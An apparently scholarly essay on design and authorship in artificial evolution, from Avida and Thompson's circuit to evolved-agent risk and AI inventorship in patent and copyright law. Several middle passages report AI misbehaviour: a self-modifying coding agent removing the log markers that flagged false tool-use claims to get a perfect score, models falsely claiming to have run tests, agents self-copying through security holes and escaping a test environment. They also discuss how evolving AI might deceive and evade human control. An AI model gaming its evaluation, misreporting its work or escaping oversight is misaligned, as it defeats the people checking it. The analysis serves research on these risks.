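A single blind guess has one chance in 27^28 of producing the weasel phrase. In bits, the difficulty is 28 × log₂ 27, or about 133, so a search that was certain to succeed would have 133 bits of active information. A fairer comparison gives the blind search as many tries as the program. Dembski and Marks analyse a version of the program that freezes each letter once it is right, which Dawkins's loop does not do. By their formula, this version has about a 52% chance of completing the phrase within 100 tries. The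 chance for 100 blind guesses is about 8 × 10^-39, so the active information is about 126 bits. *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009) arrives at about 124 bits by comparing the 10^40 tries that a blind search needs with the 728 that one version of the program takes.

It is easy to say where these bits came from, since the phrase is in the program's code and takes 133 bits to specify.

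### The case that the programmers supplied the answer

Dembski and Marks start from the "no free lunch" theorem. Under this theorem, no search does better than blind search when averaged over every possible way of scoring the candidates, because a rule of thumb that helps with some scores hurts with others. They conclude that a search that does well on a hard problem must contain knowledge of that problem, and that this "results from the action of the programmer".

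With Winston Ewert, a graduate student of Marks's, they applied this to Avida in a 2009 paper. Dembski (2009), in *Deconstructing Avida*, presents the paper as long overdue and complains that Lenski's group set out to refute Behe without ever citing him. The critics' main evidence is Lenski's own finding that EQU never evolved unless the programmers also rewarded simpler operations. They conclude that these rewards, which the paper calls "stair step active information", must have guided the search to EQU. They also found help in the ancestor's 35 idle instructions. These were all of one kind, which they consider essential for finding EQU, and Avida did worse by their measure when they filled the space with other idle instructions. They also reported that a simpler evolutionary method could find EQU in far fewer instructions, using only the knowledge that Avida's creators had supplied.

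The critics reasonably wanted anyone who publishes a simulation of evolution to state how hard the problem is, what prior knowledge the search uses, and how much that knowledge helps. *Minivida*, a simplified Avida that runs in a web browser, lets readers switch off the rewards and see what happens. Ewert later extended the critique to several other programs, including, according to *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014), Thompson's tone-detecting circuit.

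### Whether a reward contains the solution

Lenski and his co-authors anticipated this complaint in the original paper, where they wrote that some readers might accuse them of having "stacked the deck" by studying an ability that could build on simpler, useful ones. They replied that this "is precisely what evolutionary theory requires". Darwin thought that an eye could evolve only through a long series of intermediate stages, and selection can preserve those stages only if natural environments reward them too. If an ability fails to evolve in an experiment that rewards only the finished product, that isn't evidence against Darwin's theory.

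This is a good answer about biology, but it doesn't settle who wrote the EQU programs. Rewarding a behaviour doesn't supply a program that performs it, and that matters more to the question. The weasel program compares each string with the answer itself, while Avida compares only a program's output with the correct output. The software must be able to compute EQU to check for it, so the code certainly contained a specification of EQU. But the evolving programs could not copy the checking routine, and the list of rewards doesn't indicate which instructions to use or how to order them.

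The first programs to perform EQU in the 23 populations needed between 17 and 43 of their instructions to do it, and they appeared after 51 to 721 steps. If the creators had put a particular program into the rewards, it would be hard to explain why the same rewards led to such different programs.

Nobody can calculate the full active information for Avida, because nobody knows how many of the 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions perform EQU. But Dembski and Marks allow baselines other than blind search, and Lenski and colleagues published enough data to estimate how much information the rewards for simpler functions contributed. With all the rewards, 46% of populations evolved EQU. When only EQU was rewarded, none of 50 did, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The simpler rewards therefore contributed at least log₂(0.46/0.06), or roughly 3 bits, and possibly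 far more. Withdrawing one or two rewards lowered the rate from 46% to 34%, a loss of only about 0.4 bits.

The rewards mattered a great deal as a group, but removing any one or two made little difference. If the creators chose the rewards to lead to EQU, they included enough of them that evolution could skip some and still reach it by many routes. The critics' finding that a simpler method works better also suggests that the creators had not tuned Avida very carefully to produce EQU.

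The size of Avida's rewards is a better target for criticism. Nelson and Sanford, in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, found that no new logical operations evolved in Avida when mutations changed fitness by about 7.5% or less. In Lenski's experiment, even the smallest reward doubled a program's speed, and few mutations in nature are that beneficial. Their result is a reason to be cautious about treating Avida as a model of natural evolution, but it doesn't show that the programmers wrote the solutions. A larger reward for an operation strengthens selection for it without adding any information about how to perform it.

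### Help without authorship

*Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"* (2007) observes that Dembski and Marks take the logarithms of ordinary probabilities and rename them. That isn't wrong in itself, since information theorists do it all the time. But the word "information" makes the measure sound as if it tracked a message from a sender to a receiver, and a ratio of two probabilities doesn't show who changed the odds or whether anyone meant to.

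Dembski and Marks count repetition as a source of active information. Their formula gives a blind search with 1,024 tries 10 more bits of it than a search with one try. But someone who guesses at a lock all afternoon has only done more work than someone who guesses once, and doesn't know any more about the combination.

The measure also gives an odd result for Lenski's bacteria. Bacteria that could use citrate would have had almost no chance of taking over a flask without citrate in the medium. By this measure, Bernard Davis supplied a great deal of active information when he added citrate, although he did not design the bacteria.

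A defender of the critics could say that the information must still have come from somewhere. *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID* takes their view to be that the information is already present in how fitness varies between neighbouring genotypes, and that natural selection transfers it into the genotype. This is a sensible way to describe selection, but it gives less support than it seems to for crediting the creators with the design. In Avida, which programs earn a reward depends on both the list of rewards and what 26 kinds of instruction do in every possible combination. The creators wrote these rules but had not worked out their consequences. Similarly, Euclid's axioms imply theorems he never thought of, and other people get the credit for proving them.

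The demand for an earlier source of information also applies to the people who set up the selection. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) also count the information needed to find a good search in the first place. Felsenstein and English (2015) dispute a later version of the theory in *Fitness surfaces and searches*. Dembski still defends the principle that searches redistribute information from earlier sources in *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), an episode of the podcast ID The Future. But Avida's programmers learned logic from teachers and textbooks. If information always comes from an earlier source, they only redistributed it too. Anyone who treats the programmers as the original source needs a separate reason to think that minds can create information and selection can't.

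Active information measures how much a set-up improved the odds, if people agree on what to compare the set-up with. It can't be used to determine who designed the system, because that depends on what people intended and what they worked out for themselves, which the formula doesn't include.

### Evolution that needs the right conditions

Unlike Behe and Dembski, the theologian Rope Kojonen accepts that natural selection can produce complex organs. In a 2021 book, he argued that evolution can produce something like an eye without divine intervention, but only if working forms of life are arranged so that small steps can lead from one to another. He thinks a designer explains such favourable conditions better than luck does, and that evolution and design are therefore compatible.

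In *Response*, Kojonen (2022) answers six scholars who discussed the book in a 2022 symposium in the journal Zygon, and explains why he uses evolutionary software as a model. Engineers choose the conditions, let evolution run, and get products that can "still be reflective of an engineer's intelligence". One of the six, the computer scientist Peter Jeavons, supported him with evidence from his own field, where people have to choose the details of an evolutionary program and its environment very carefully to get good results in a reasonable time. NASA's elaborate scoring rules and the 50 Avida populations that never found EQU are consistent with this.

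Other contributors were less convinced that design adds anything. The philosopher Meghan Page asked what design was supposed to explain, citing a cavefish that has lost its eyes. The fish's history explains this loss, she argued, and a hypothesis about a designer does not. Kojonen replied that not every feature has to be part of the plan. Bethany Sollereder, who works on science and religion, suggested that the information in living things might come entirely from their environment, in which case biology might contain no design beyond whatever design is in the laws of physics. Kojonen is willing to accept the environment as the source, because he thinks the environment also had to be designed.

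The comparison with software is weaker than Kojonen and Jeavons suggest. Engineers have to tune their programs because they want a particular result soon. Unless eyes were a goal, nature didn't need tuning in that sense, since evolution could have produced something else. Ray's Tierra had no target and readily produced parasites. But Tierra also gives Kojonen some support, because Ray had to devise a language in which programs often survived a mutation.

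In artificial evolution, we already know that someone chose the conditions. It is less clear whether designing the conditions amounts to designing whatever they produce. The theologian Mats Wahlberg, writing about God and natural evil, distinguishes what a designer intends from what a designer merely foresees. In his example, God makes hedgehogs slow and knows that cars will kill many of them, but he intends only that hedgehogs behave like hedgehogs. Avida's creators likewise intended to reward any program that performed EQU. They did not intend the mutation that destroyed NAND just before EQU appeared, and unlike Wahlberg's God, they did not foresee it either.

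## How far the creators control what evolves

Avida's creators did not foresee the mutation that led to EQU, but they could have stopped the run, changed the rewards or deleted any program they disliked. People who set up evolution may control the conditions in which it happens, which variants reproduce, or which traits the products end up with. A pigeon breeder like Sebright had a good deal of control over all three, which makes them easy to confuse, but in artificial evolution people often control some without controlling the others.

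### Conditions, reproduction and traits

In Tierra, Ray controlled little except the conditions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) compares this kind of set-up to natural selection, because the programs compete for limited resources and nobody has set a target, and compares using a fitness function to breeding horses by mating the fastest ones. A fitness function lets the people who wrote it control which programs reproduce, even when they aren't supervising the run. Engineers usually use one, because they want a particular result.

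People can also share control over reproduction with the environment. *Embodied artificial evolution* describes populations of robots or other physical units in which each unit's own controller, rather than a central program, determines when it mates and with which partner. Selection comes from the environment, sometimes combined with a task that people have set. The people who built such robots might still be able to switch them off, but they would not choose the parents.

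People who control a population's conditions and reproduction may still not control which traits evolve. When Lenski's team replayed its experiment, the ability to use citrate rarely evolved again.

Creators may be able to predict a trait without controlling it. Ray did not expect parasites to evolve in Tierra, but *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* notes that similar interactions appear in other simulated ecosystems and in nature, and suggests that only a limited set of such interactions is possible. If so, anyone who builds a world like Tierra today should expect parasites, even though they may not want them and can't predict which instructions the parasites will contain.

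People can write every line of a program and still not know what it will do. Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result in computer science that, for many programs, the only way to find out is to run them. So a surprising product does not prove that the creators lacked control over the set-up.

### High scores for the wrong thing

People who write a fitness function control which traits evolve only to the extent that the function measures what they want. Lehman and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a legged robot to walk stably and scores each candidate by how far it walks before it falls. If each trial lasts 20 seconds, a robot that sprints 15 metres and then crashes will outscore one that walks steadily and covers 10. This happens without any error in the code, because the score rewards distance rather than stability.

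Gaming the score means scoring well in a way that the people who chose the score did not want. A mild form of it delayed Thompson's experiment until he changed his formula to stop rewarding circuits that merely passed their input to their output.

To find out how common, or at least how varied, such surprises are, Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on the field's mailing lists for their stories. They received 90 and published 32, from the work of more than 50 researchers. In one group of cases, the fitness function did not reward what the researchers intended. In another, the evolved products exploited unknown bugs in software or hardware. The researchers usually treated these results as obstacles and fixed the bug or changed the experiment. They often left the episode out of the published paper, so the stories spread mostly by word of mouth.

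People presumably sent in their most entertaining stories, so the collection shows that gaming happens in many laboratories but not how often. Gaming is still to be expected, because selection multiplies any variant that raises its score by triggering a bug in the simulator, whereas an engineer who noticed the bug would have a reason to report it. Bugs that lower scores do little harm, because selection removes the variants that trigger them.

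The coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own code. Language models sometimes claim to have used a tool, for example to run a test, when they have not. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that the evaluation relied on markers in the agents' logs to detect such false claims, and that one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers without fixing the underlying problem. The sprinting robot has to cover the distance it gets points for, but an agent that can edit code may be able to change what its evaluators see without changing what they care about.

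### Searching harder for the wrong behaviour

Lo and Zhao, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, built a mathematical model in which a more powerful search makes these problems worse.

The model starts with a large population whose members reproduce without mating. In each generation, every individual takes action *a* with probability *f*, which it inherits, and action *b* otherwise. The environment favours one action per generation, *a* with probability *p* and *b* otherwise. Individuals that took the favoured action have *m* offspring each, and the others have none.

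If *f* were 1, everyone would take action *a*, and the population would die out the first time the environment favoured *b*. Over many generations, the population grows fastest when *f* equals *p*, because it then spreads its bets in the right proportions. For any other *f*, the growth it loses in an average generation is:

loss = p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the relative entropy between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure in information theory of how much one distribution differs from another. The loss is zero when *f* equals *p*, and for small errors it grows roughly with the square of the error.

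Suppose that *p* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.6. The loss is 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25, or about 0.23. Over ten generations in which the environment favours *a* nine times and *b* once, a population with the best behaviour grows by a factor of m^10 × 0.9^9 × 0.1. The population with *f* = 0.6 grows by a factor of m^10 × 0.6^9 × 0.4, which is about a tenth as much.

Lo and Zhao then introduce an agent that can improve its own behaviour. In each generation it produces several variants of itself, each moved a random part of the way towards a target value of *f*. An evaluator keeps the variant closest to the target, and the agent then moves a little closer by learning. With the right target, this is much faster than natural selection. In one set of simulations, the best value of *f* changed from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one individual in 10,000 already had the new value. Natural selection alone took 145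 generations on average to eliminate 99% of the loss. The agent took 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten.

Their Theorem 5 covers what happens if the evaluator has the wrong target. If the best value is 0.9 but the evaluator's target is 0.6, the agent converges on 0.6, with a permanent loss of about 0.23. Producing more variants only gets it to 0.6 sooner. Measured against the evaluator's target, the agent improves as quickly as it would if the target were right, so the error can't be detected from its scores.

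The formula also implies that the damage depends on where the agent starts. An agent that starts at 0.5 has a loss of about 0.37, so moving to 0.6 is an improvement, though it stops well short of the best behaviour. An agent that starts at 0.8 has a loss below 0.04, and the same search makes that loss about six times as large.

In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the population, because some individuals have the right behaviour from the start and never change it. If they are again one in 10,000, they take about 41 generations to catch up with the agent's lineage once it has settled at 0.6. If the evaluator's target were 0.85 instead, they would need about 850 generations, because a small error gives them only a small advantage. A nearly correct evaluator therefore does less damage per generation, but natural selection takes much longer to correct the population.

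Most creators can't count on this correction. NASA's antennas could reproduce only if they scored well, so no lineage could succeed through a trait the score left out. Lo and Zhao also assume that the behaviour that reproduces best in the real environment is the behaviour people want. In Tierra, parasitic programs reproduced very well, but they were not what someone seeking useful programs would have wanted. The theorem can't be used to estimate how often evaluators are wrong, because it assumes an error that nobody notices or fixes. It does explain why improving the search doesn't remove the need to improve the score.

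### Breeders and ecosystems

If people can lose control over traits while still controlling reproduction, they may lose even more if they give up control over reproduction too. A dispute about whether this could happen with AI goes back to Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks expects many AI agents to act in the world at once, and compares dangerous ones to an invasive species. He contrasts this with accounts of AI risk in which a single system escapes from a leading company's server room and pursues its objective to extremes. If the agents meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, he argues, selection will shape them in ways that are bad for people, and only the strength of the effect is uncertain. He doesn't expect selection to favour every extreme, since an agent that pursues power regardless of the consequences may reproduce less well.

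In their reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich agreed with him that highly intelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment does the selecting and human control erodes. They argue that ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple systems, so the danger doesn't depend on machines becoming more intelligent than people. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an article from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals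 it infects. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that physical robots with the intelligence of an animal could do serious harm, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do.

Müller and his co-authors think breeders can lose control too. Farmers have bred for traits such as more milk or bigger fruit, which don't help a cow or a tomato plant escape, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system deceive people and evade their control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that any imperfect control over reproduction selects for the ability to get around it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

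Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. People have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs now far outplay the best humans but are no harder to control. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence alone makes a system rebellious. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard, so it has nowhere to escape to, and its score measures exactly what people want from it, which is to win. An agent that writes and runs code does have somewhere to escape to, and its score doesn't measure exactly what people want from it.

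The two sides also disagree about what counts as breeding. Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose weights are public. Müller and his co-authors argue that this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry, because platforms may select for models that hold people's attention and attackers may select for models that break into computers. Boudry replies that the people doing the selecting are still breeders, even if some of them are bad ones. No central programme produced medieval crops and dog breeds either. Thousands of people made their own choices, often without thinking about it, and their different tastes made the breeds diverge.

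Boudry is right that this isn't blind selection, but which people are in control matters to the question of who designed the product. Once a company releases a model for anyone to modify, the company no longer decides which variants spread. Humans collectively may still control reproduction after the original creators have lost control of it.

PNAS published a short version of Boudry's argument with a response, *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even human-controlled breeding of AI can go wrong. They say that as systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, which biologists call the phenotype, and that tests of this behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk. But he points out that breeders judged dogs by their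 outward traits for thousands of years, without understanding genetics, and still domesticated them.

The comparison with dogs understates the harm a rare fault can do in an AI system. Suppose a system does something disastrous once in a million uses. Ten thousand tests would have only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault, but ten million uses would lead to about ten disasters on average. A breeder may also miss a rare fault in a dog, but each dog is a separate animal and can be in only one place. A company can run identical copies of an AI system in many places at once, and a fault that its tests missed is in all of them.

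Müller and colleagues also cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, exploiting security holes to do so. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but think it could make an ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so he and Müller's group disagree mostly about how close such a scenario is. A reader of his essay objected that a group of OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Those agents are still not feral in Boudry's sense, since a dog that bites a neighbour is domesticated if its owner decides whether it breeds, but the incident shows that domestication in this sense guarantees little about behaviour.

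It may not always be obvious when a population has passed from one scenario to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but think regulators can't act on it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing a system's ability to evolve by examining the whole system around a model, not just the model.

### Undesigned or badly designed

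The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the main examples in the PNAS exchange about danger, also bears on who designed what. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry considers it domesticated because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. Boudry has the better case on the facts about reproduction, but the system still produced the agent that removed the markers.

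One could conclude either that the researchers did not design that agent, since nobody would design a product to defeat their own test, or that they designed it badly. When a bridge collapses or ordinary software crashes, people blame the design without doubting that there was one.

The comparison with bridges holds only up to a point. If a bridge falls because a girder was too thin, the engineer who specified that girder made a mistake. Nobody decided that the agent should remove the markers. The researchers' mistake was in the evaluation, which an agent could satisfy by hiding the evidence. They designed that flawed evaluation, but it doesn't follow that they designed the trick that exploited it.

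Whether the creators wanted a trait also can't settle by itself whether they designed it. Lehman and colleagues collected pleasant surprises as well as unpleasant ones, including clever solutions that the researchers had thought impossible. The same process of variation and scoring produced both. If an unwanted trick shows that the creators weren't the designers, an unexpected success should show it too. Creators who claim the successes as their designs because they wrote the score have to accept the failures as their designs for the same reason.

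It is more useful to ask what the creators would have had to do differently. The people who scored the robots by distance could have scored them by how steadily they walked, and could have seen the need for this beforehand by considering how a falling robot would score. It therefore makes sense to say that they designed the robot's gait badly, at least in the respect that the score was supposed to control. Ray had set no task that his parasites failed to perform, so they weren't a design failure, but it doesn't follow that he designed them.

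Many cases fall between these two, because the flaw in the score was foreseeable but not obvious. People judging such a case afterwards will tend to be too harsh, since almost any flaw looks like carelessness once a population has exploited it. Lehman and colleagues warn about this hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable something was once it has happened.

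## Who gets the credit

A patent application has to name an inventor and a scientific paper has to name authors, even if philosophers can leave open how much of an evolved antenna its engineers designed. The institutions that give this credit made most of their rules long before anyone evolved a circuit, and they disagree about how much of the result a person must have had in mind to receive credit.

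### Conception in patent law

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In the United States the right begins with the inventor, and courts identify the inventor by *conception*, the forming in the mind of a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The US Patent and Trademark Office applied this test to work done with AI in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). An inventor must have a particular solution to the problem, "not just a general goal or research plan", and the idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive experiments.

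Thompson did not meet this standard when he started his run. He had the goal of a circuit that could tell two tones apart and a plan for getting one, but he had none of the wiring in mind.

American courts have a doctrine, called simultaneous conception and reduction to practice, for fields where nobody can work out the answer beforehand. "Reduction to practice" means making the invention and showing that it works. In *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, considered the gene for a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. Scientists knew the gene existed and had ideas about how to find it, but could not say what it was made of. The court held that in such a case nobody has conceived the gene until someone isolates it.

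The same court limited the doctrine in *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994). Scientists at a drug company had decided to use the compound AZT against HIV before government researchers tested it on the virus in human cells. The court held that, for most of the patents in dispute, the company's scientists had already conceived the invention because they had a specific compound and use in mind. They didn't need to know that it would work.

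Thompson's circuit is more like the gene than like AZT. By the reasoning in *Amgen*, he would have conceived it at the end of the run, when he had the 1,800 bits and knew from his tests that they worked. He would not need to explain how the circuit measured time. The US Supreme Court wrote in a 1911 case about rubber tyres that an inventor may be "baldly empirical" and need not understand the scientific principles. But to get a patent, he would also have to show other people how to make the circuit, which would be difficult because a copy built from separate chips did not work.

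A harder problem is that conception has to happen in the inventor's own mind. If a colleague had handed Thompson the finished string of bits, the colleague would have been the inventor, however well Thompson understood it afterwards. But when scientists isolate a gene that nature produced, nobody says they got the idea from nature. So it matters whether an evolutionary run is more like a colleague or more like nature.

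In its 2025 guidance, the USPTO treats AI systems and "other computational models" as tools, like laboratory equipment, rather than colleagues, even when they generate ideas. A person must still have conceived the invention by the usual standard, but the guidance doesn't explain how someone conceives an idea that a tool generated. The February 2024 guidance, which the USPTO has since rescinded in full, was more specific. Under it, someone who merely recognised a system's output as an invention was not necessarily an inventor, but someone who built the system to solve a specific problem could be. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions rest on the same court decisions, and that the new one mainly encourages examiners to be more willing to grant patents. Examiners presume that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so the issue will probably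 arise only when someone challenges a patent in court.

### The DABUS cases

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents in several countries on a food container with a fractal wall, and he named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. He said that DABUS had invented the container independently, so courts had to consider an invention in which no person claimed a part.

In the United States, the Federal Circuit held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a natural person can be an inventor, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in 2023. In Britain, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, the Court of Appeal found that Thaler had no entitlement to a patent because he accepted that he was not the inventor. The UK Supreme Court agreed in December 2023. Thaler had argued that he owned what his machine, DABUS, produced, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf,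 but the court replied that this principle covers only physical things, which inventions are not. It added that the case might well have ended differently if he had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. His loss therefore depended on what he said about his role, and the court did not have to decide whether it was true.

Germany's Federal Patent Court accepted a form that named the inventor as "Stephen L. Thaler, PhD who prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to create the invention", according to IPWatchdog's *German Decision Could Provide an Answer to AI Inventorship* (2022). The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, upheld this in *DABUS* (2024). The court treated the words about prompting as legally irrelevant because they made it clear enough that DABUS was only the means Thaler had used. It rejected another version that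 named Thaler as the inventor on the form but said in the description of the container that DABUS had created it.

Under the German ruling, a person can be the inventor of something found with AI if their contribution significantly influenced the overall success. The contribution doesn't have to be inventive in itself. The court listed several things that might be enough:

- making or owning the system
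- programming or training it in a special way
- starting the search that found the invention
- checking the results and selecting among them

The list could almost describe how people set up and run evolution, but the court declined to say which of these contributions are enough. It said only that there is always some human contribution, because no known system searches for inventions without any human preparation or influence.

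NASA's engineers would easily pass the German test, since they chose the single arm and the scoring and then accepted the result. In the United States they would have to argue that they conceived the antenna's shape when the run ended. The German court said that a human contribution always exists. Every artificial system does have a maker, but the court left open whether merely making or owning one is enough. The court also didn't establish that Thaler invented the container, and it noted that patent officials can't check this at the application stage.

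### Koza's patented controllers

Inventors had obtained patents on evolved products before any of these cases. In July 2002 John Koza and two colleagues applied for a patent on controllers evolved through genetic programming, and received it on 25 January 2005. A controller adjusts one thing to keep another on target, as a car's cruise control adjusts the fuel to hold a speed. The most common type, the PID controller, responds to the present error, the accumulated error and how quickly the error is changing. Someone has to set the strength of each response. In 1995 the engineers Karl Åström and Tore Hägglund published rules for doing this that outperformed those the industry had used for decades.

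Keane, Koza and Streeter, in *Apparatus for improved general-purpose PID and non-PID controllers*, claim a better set. Their rule for the strength of the response to the present error is:

strength = 0.72 × K × e^(−1.6/K + 1.2/K²) − 0.001234000198 × T − 6.117274273 × 10⁻⁶

K is the strength at which the controlled system would start to oscillate, and T is how long each oscillation would take. The first term is Åström and Hägglund's rule, and evolution added the rest. The patent also covers three non-PID controllers. The inventors tested their controllers on systems from the 16 that Åström and Hägglund had used and on 18 more.

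Nobody had a number like 0.001234000198 in mind beforehand. But after the run ended, the three men could write the rule down exactly, test it and tell other engineers how to use it. That puts them in a better position than Thompson would have been, because a formula works the same way wherever someone applies it. The patent names all three as inventors.

Popular Science (2006) nevertheless called it one of the first patents granted to a "nonhuman designer", and treated it as a kind of Turing test because the examiner did not know that a computer had produced the invention. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the examiner could have known all about Koza's method and still granted the patent. American law requires an invention to be non-obvious to people who work in the field, but forbids examiners to reject it because of how it was made. The test in German law is similarly whether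 earlier work suggested the solution, regardless of what the inventor was thinking.

Koza had a better argument for calling his software inventive. In 1995 it produced a circuit from unconnected components, and a colleague recognised it as an already patented filter. Koza then set his computers to reproduce other patented inventions, reasoning that people consider it inventive to come up with something patentable. Koza, Keane and colleagues report in *Automatic Creation of Human-Competitive Programs and Controllers by Means of Genetic Programming* that one of their evolved controllers infringed an existing patent. His software also evolved a telescope eyepiece from 75,000 random lens systems. After 295 generations, the eyepiece had a field of view 10 degrees wider than the 55 degrees of a patented one, and it did not infringe the patent.

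The argument assumes that reinventing something is as hard as inventing it. When Koza's team set out to match an existing eyepiece, they already knew that a lens with such a wide field was possible and worth having. The first inventors may have had to discover that as well. Popular Science makes the related point that a person can't use an invention machine to invent the car without first wanting a horseless carriage.

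### Plants that nobody planned

Plant breeders depend on mutations and chance crosses, so plant law has dealt with unplanned products for much longer. The US Plant Patent Act of 1930 offers a patent to anyone who "invents or discovers and asexually reproduces" a new variety, for example by grafting. Courts have interpreted "discovers" more narrowly than its ordinary meaning, which would seem to cover someone who simply finds a plant.

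In 1980 Walter Beineke noticed two white oaks in someone else's front yard. They were more than a hundred years old, with excellent timber and strong central stems. He planted their acorns, watched the offspring for several years, then propagated the original trees asexually and confirmed that the copies were identical. He applied for patents on both trees, and the Patent Office refused. The Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in *In re Beineke* (2012) because a patentable plant must owe its creation to plant breeding or similar work, and the applicant must have contributed to that creation. In 1930 Congress had considered and rejected a bill that would have covered "finding a thing already existing".

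Neither condition requires a plan. The Patent Office argued that the law protects new varieties that breeders create "either intentionally or by accident". A breeder can therefore patent an unexpected mutant that appears in their orchard, but Beineke could not patent his oaks, although he may have put more thought into choosing them.

Most other countries with plant breeders' rights follow the convention of the International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants (UPOV), which is more generous to people who select. UPOV's *The Notion of Breeder and Common Knowledge* (2002) gives the history. At a conference in Paris in 1957, the French government asked whether "true creations" were only those that came from acting directly on a plant's genetic structure. The delegates decided that it didn't matter whether the original variation was natural or artificial. A later committee considered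 protecting only "creative selection work", but the final text left that condition out. The 1991 version defines a breeder as a person who "bred, or discovered and developed, a variety". Discovery here means selecting within natural variation, and development means propagating and evaluating the selected plants.

*Explanatory Notes on the Definition of Breeder* (UPOV, 2013) excludes anyone who merely finds a plant, or who finds an existing variety and propagates it unchanged. This is consistent with the 2002 paper, which allows a breeder to propagate a mutant unchanged, because a single mutant branch isn't yet a variety. It becomes one when somebody establishes that its descendants are distinct from known varieties, uniform, and stable from one generation to the next.

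The United States also belongs to UPOV and has a second system for protecting plants besides patents. The U.S. Code's *Definitions and rules of construction* for that system treats anyone who "directs the final breeding" or "discovers and develops a variety" as a breeder. The system has covered asexually propagated plants since 2018, so someone who did today what Beineke did might have a claim under it but not under the patent statute.

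The American system for plant varieties expressly excludes bacteria, but if Lenski's citrate-eating bacteria were plants, his group would have a good case under UPOV's definition, because they noticed the trait, showed that it was heritable and kept the population going. They would also have a reasonable case by the standard in *Beineke*, since the trait arose in populations they had founded and were cultivating. So plant law could reward them for a variety they had not planned or bred for.

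UPOV's convention also lets national laws treat whoever commissioned the work as the breeder. A company that orders a new wheat can therefore be its breeder, even though ordering a chair doesn't make a customer its designer. These rules are meant to encourage people to find, preserve and distribute useful plants, which a company can do without having had the idea for any of them.

### Copyright and the form of a work

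Copyright is less favourable than patent law to people who use evolution, because it protects the form of a work, while a patent usually protects what an invention does. NASA's engineers decided how their antenna should radiate and let the evolutionary run determine its shape. An artist who makes a picture the same way has not chosen its form, which is what copyright would protect.

Thaler tested this too, with a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. His application listed a program called the Creativity Machine as the only author and himself as the owner, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined the case without comment on 2 March 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme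 Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). As in Britain, Thaler's own description of his role hurt his case. He argued on appeal that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the court would not consider the argument because he had given it up earlier.

In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, the Copyright Office considered people who do claim authorship. It concluded that writing prompts does not, with the technology then available, give people enough control over a picture to make them its authors. The Office compared repeatedly revising a prompt to rolling dice again, because it produces more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. People can still own the copyright in what they add themselves, such as a drawing that remains visible in the output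 or a creative arrangement of several pictures. Jason Allen said he had used at least 624 prompts to make one image, but the Office had earlier refused to register it because he would not exclude the parts that the software had generated.

The report compares choosing among such outputs to tending a "living garden", a phrase from *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011). In 1984 the artist Chapman Kelley planted two huge ovals of wildflowers in a Chicago park. Twenty years later the park district cut the garden to less than half its size and changed its shape, and Kelley sued under a law that protects works of visual art from mutilation. The appeals court ruled that a living garden doesn't have the kind of author that copyright requires. Kelley had chosen the species and where to plant them, but their colours, shapes and growth came mostly from nature. The court also held that a garden changes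 too much to count as a fixed work.

The second reason wouldn't apply to most evolutionary art, because a picture stays the same once someone saves it, but the first reason might. In his installation *Galápagos* (1997), Karl Sims showed animated forms on twelve screens, and visitors stood in front of a form to select it for breeding. Sims wrote the software and exhibited the work under his name, but he did not choose the forms that appeared, and no visitor chose more than a few of their ancestors.

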